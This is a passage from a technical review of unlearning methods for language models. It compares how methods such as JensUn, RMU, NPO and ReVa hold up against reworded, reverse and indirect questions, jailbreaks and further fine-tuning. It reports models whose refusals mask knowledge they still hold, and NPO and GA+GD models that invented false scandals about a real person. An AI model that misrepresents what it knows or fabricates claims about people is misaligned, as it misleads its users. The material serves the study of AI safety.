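The damage is much worse when the retain data has no examples close to the forgotten topic. Peleg and colleagues trained models to forget the Challenger disaster without including other facts about the shuttle in the retain data. Accuracy on those facts, such as the year of its first flight, fell from 44% to zero with both JensUn and its successor, JensUn++. The JensUn model even failed to say which letter is the first to appear twice in the word "Challenger". It replied "No double '1'", which starts with the same word as its refusal.

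Models trained with untargeted methods also lost most of the nearby facts, so the problem isn't limited to refusals. Accuracy on those facts fell to 16% with NPO and to 12% with PDU, which flattens the logits.

Peleg and colleagues improved the retain data considerably by adding questions about the shuttle itself, unrelated uses of the word "Challenger", and other subjects phrased like the forget questions, and this helped retention. They built similar data for three more topics and made a Llama model forget all four, one after another. Average accuracy across the topics on the retain questions closest to the forgotten material was 44% before unlearning, 39% after JensUn++, 31% after PDU and 25% after JensUn. With suitable data, a refusal method can therefore preserve closely related facts better than a flattening method.

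### Whether a refusal counts as forgetting

One side of this dispute holds that knowledge has only been hidden if it stays probable inside the model. *Distinguishable Deletion* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) objects that refusal methods leave the underlying knowledge intact, so adversarial prompts can bring it back. It mainly criticises prompts and filters that leave the weights unchanged, but the same objection can be made to refusal training, because the old answers stay highly probable after it. Singh and colleagues are similarly strict, taking the right to be forgotten to mean that nobody can recover the information at all.

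The other side gives more weight to what users read. Peleg and colleagues consider uncontrolled output ethically and legally unacceptable because it may be gibberish or a harmful falsehood. When they asked about a 2007 incident in Britney Spears's life, models trained with NPO and GA+GD produced false scandals about her. Yuan and colleagues also favour output that avoids the subject or states that the model doesn't know the answer.

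Meaningless text avoids false claims, but it is useless to the person asking and easy to notice. If the model produces strings of Cyrillic letters only for people whose data was deleted, anyone can find out who requested deletion by trying names. A refusal doesn't reveal this if the model gives the same reply about people who never appeared in its training data, but an odd, fixed phrase would. JensUn++ takes its refusal from the original model's replies to unanswerable questions, which should make it hard to distinguish from an ordinary reply.

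Much of the disagreement depends on who might try to get the information. Users of a hosted chat service see only the replies, so a reliable refusal may be enough to keep someone's information from them. Anyone who can download and retrain the model can get past the refusal, so it matters what the weights still contain.

### Whether the refusal is honest

Refusals can also mislead users about what a model still knows. Gu and colleagues call an unlearned model dishonest if it confidently reproduces forgotten facts, invents substitutes, or refuses at first but answers after a rewording or a mild follow-up. They tested for this with WMDP's hazardous biology questions.

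IDK+AP and ME+GD failed in opposite ways. IDK+AP often produced refusals, even when the question was repeated, but multiple-choice questions revealed knowledge that the refusals had masked. ME+GD produced admissions of ignorance on only 3.6% of the questions.

Gu and colleagues also added refusals to models that had already lost much of the knowledge. These models had been trained with either RMU, which pushes the model's internal activations on forget text in a random direction, or BLUR, a method from the same family.

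| Training | Refused at first | Refused both times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| ME+GD | 3.6% | 3.1% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| RMU, then IDK+AP | 63.4% | 26.2% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.3% | 63.0% |

In the fourth row, RMU had already removed much of the knowledge, so a refusal was usually accurate, yet 59% of the refusals disappeared when the question came up again. Refusals can therefore be fragile even when little of the knowledge remains in the model.

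ReVa, the method that Gu and colleagues propose, trains the model's internal state instead of its wording. It first finds the direction *r* in the activations that goes with expressing ignorance, using 20 prompts that the model refused. It then moves the activations *M* on forget text toward that direction:

loss = average of ‖M − c·r‖² over the tokens, where *c* sets the target size

This took about six minutes, compared with three and a half hours for IDK+AP. After BLUR and ReVa, 98% of first refusals persisted through the follow-up.

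But the admissions of ignorance didn't carry over to multiple-choice questions. When Gu and colleagues added "I don't know" as a fifth option, the two ReVa models chose it 7% and 9% of the time, less than the 20% expected from random choice. Models trained with gradient-ascent methods such as NPO chose it far more often, but they were avoiding the other options rather than recognising their own ignorance, as they still chose the fifth option when it was replaced with "I like the weather in California". With the option's position shuffled, NPO picked "I don't know" 19% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 18%.

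This is good evidence that refusal training alone can create a false impression of forgetting. It is weaker evidence on whether ME training makes a model dishonest. A model that produces meaningless text does not admit a limitation, but the text is unlikely to deceive anyone, whereas a fluent invented answer could. The experiments also cover only one benchmark and do not test the effects of further training.

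### Erasing first and refusing afterwards

Yang and colleagues try to satisfy both sides with a method called EUA, which weakens the knowledge during training and adds a refusal when the model is used. It relies on a quantity called free energy, which they take as a measure of whether the model has an answer available:

E = −log Σ_j e^(z_j)

Large logits give a low energy and small logits a high one. For logits of 4.57, 0, 0 and 0, the energy is −4.60. Training adds a penalty to the ordinary retain loss:

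penalty = Σ max(m_F − E, 0)² over forget positions + Σ max(E − m_R, 0)² over retain positions

The penalty pushes the energy on forget text above m_F and keeps the energy on retain text below m_R. Both limits come from the original model's logits, where m_F is the energy of the lower half and m_R is the energy of the upper half. In the example, m_F is −0.69 and m_R is −4.58, so a forget position starts with a penalty of 15.3 and a retain position starts with none.

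When the finished model drafts a reply, the system averages the highest token energies in the draft. If the average is above a threshold, the user sees a stock refusal instead of the draft.

The next table shows results on forget10 with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. All scores run from 0 to 10, and higher is better. A language model judged the quality of the replies to questions from the forget set.

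| Training | Erasing | Retention | Quality of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 7.9 | 6.3 |
| DPO | 5.9 | 7.3 | 7.5 |
| NPO | 7.0 | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| RMU | 7.8 | 7.2 | 0.3 |
| EUA | 9.5 | 7.8 | 8.7 |

Among the earlier methods, DPO gave the best replies but erased the least, while RMU erased the most and gave the worst replies. EUA did best on all three scores. Its refusals were also reliable on an 8-billion-parameter model, where the system flagged every forget question, with or without a jailbreak prompt.

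Refusal training leads in reply quality partly because its refusals are prewritten, and developers could add such refusals to other methods. Sasaki and colleagues did something similar after flattening the model's predictions, so a hosted ME-trained model needn't show its users gibberish. But anyone running the model on their own computer could skip that step.

Free energy is also an imperfect measure of knowledge, because high energy doesn't prove that an answer is gone. Subtracting 5 from every logit in the example raises the energy from −4.60 to 0.40, but the first token still has a probability of 0.97. In practice, the gradient lowers each logit in proportion to its token's probability, so training lowers the leading token's logit most. The erasing score doesn't use energy, so its rise to 9.5 is better evidence that the old answers became harder to obtain.

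### Reworded, reversed and indirect questions

If refusals only hide knowledge, rewording the question might bring it back. Singh and colleagues tested this with 15 paraphrases of each forget question, and also added retain questions and answers to the prompt. They counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed every time. Llama-3.2-3B answered correctly at least once for 76% of the facts before unlearning, 32% after DPO and none after JensUn.

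JensUn had trained on five other paraphrases of each question, but it also reached zero without them when training ran for 60 passes instead of 10. Adding to the question a hint with the first letters of the answer didn't help the model either, although this is a weaker test than supplying the beginning of its reply.

Plain refusal training did far worse on RWKU, where the model still answered 75% of the forget questions under the same strict test, compared with 79% before training. This is probably due more to the settings than to the method. Singh and colleagues kept the benchmark's default settings, and accuracy on the retain questions barely changed, so training seems to have hardly altered the model. Ye and colleagues got much more forgetting from refusal training on the same benchmark.

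Peleg and colleagues went beyond paraphrases. A reverse question gives the fact and asks for the topic, such as "Which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?" An indirect question replaces the topic's name with clues, for instance by referring to the disaster of January 1986. The table shows the share of Challenger facts that each model still knew after training only on direct questions:

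| Training | Direct questions | Direct or indirect questions | Reverse questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 92% | 100% |
| NPO | 16% | 28% | 92% |
| PDU | 12% | 24% | 92% |
| RMU | 4% | 80% | 100% |
| JensUn | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| JensUn++ | 0% | 0% | 4% |

Refusals carried over to new kinds of question much better than the effects of the untargeted methods did. PDU, the method here most similar to ME training, flattened answer probabilities but barely affected reverse questions. After PDU, the model was unlikely to answer "73 seconds" to a question about Challenger, but still likely to answer "Challenger" to a question about 73 seconds.

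JensUn and JensUn++, the refusal methods, may have achieved this success partly by refusing too much. The same models failed every question about the shuttle's other history, so they may have learned to avoid the whole subject. Adding reverse questions and closer retain examples to the training data removed most of this ambiguity. Both methods then left no facts known under any type of question, while PDU still left 36%. Yuan and colleagues' ME loss might do better than PDU on reverse questions because it also flattens predictions on the question, where the topic's name appears, but none of these experiments included it.

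Forgetting four topics in turn was harder. The next table counts a fact as known if any question revealed it, and also gives the share of gibberish among replies to forget questions:

| Training | Facts still known | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 0.4% |
| NPO | 29% | 25% |
| PDU | 33% | 80% |
| JensUn | 14% | 77% |
| JensUn++ | 3% | 0% |

JensUn's 77% shows that training toward a refusal doesn't guarantee a readable one. JensUn++, which trains on complete refusals, produced no gibberish. Its share of known facts stayed at 3% under role-play, other languages and further jailbreak techniques, none of them used in training.

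### Further training

Developers often fine-tune a model again after unlearning, and this can bring forgotten facts back even if the new data never mentions them. Singh and colleagues trained their unlearned models further, either on unrelated general knowledge or on the retain questions. The table shows the share of forget questions that the models could answer in at least one wording:

| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After unrelated training | After training on retain questions |
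|---|---|---|---|
| GA+GD | 1% | 48% | 53% |
| RMU | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| Cross-entropy toward a refusal | 2% | 43% | 51% |
| JensUn | 1% | 3% | 3% |

The last two methods train toward the same kind of refusal, yet one lost most of its forgetting and the other kept nearly all of it. A refusal target therefore doesn't by itself make forgetting easy to undo. GA+GD directly lowers the probability of the old answers, but its forgetting was just as easy to undo as the cross-entropy method's, so a low probability after unlearning doesn't prove that the model has lost the knowledge.

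The bounded loss may explain JensUn's advantage, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because Singh and colleagues tuned each method separately and JensUn ended up with a learning rate about three times that of the cross-entropy method. Longer unlearning also helped. With half as many steps, JensUn's share rose to 23% after training on the retain questions.

JensUn also did fairly well in a harder test. After further training on two of the five forgotten topics, the model could answer at most 9 of 60 questions about the other three. Storing the weights at lower precision, which can bring back knowledge after some unlearning methods, did not recover any of the forgotten facts.

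Unlearning the four topics in sequence also tested whether the effect of JensUn++ lasts, since each new topic meant more training. By the end, knowledge of the first three topics was still at 0%, and all the remaining knowledge was about the last one, Britney Spears's conservatorship.

None of these tests included ME+GD or IDK+AP. The closest evidence on ME training is discouraging, because Sasaki and colleagues found that further training on a few hundred ordinary examples partly undid their flattening. Giving models from both methods the same further training would show whether ME training's much lower probabilities make its forgetting last longer.
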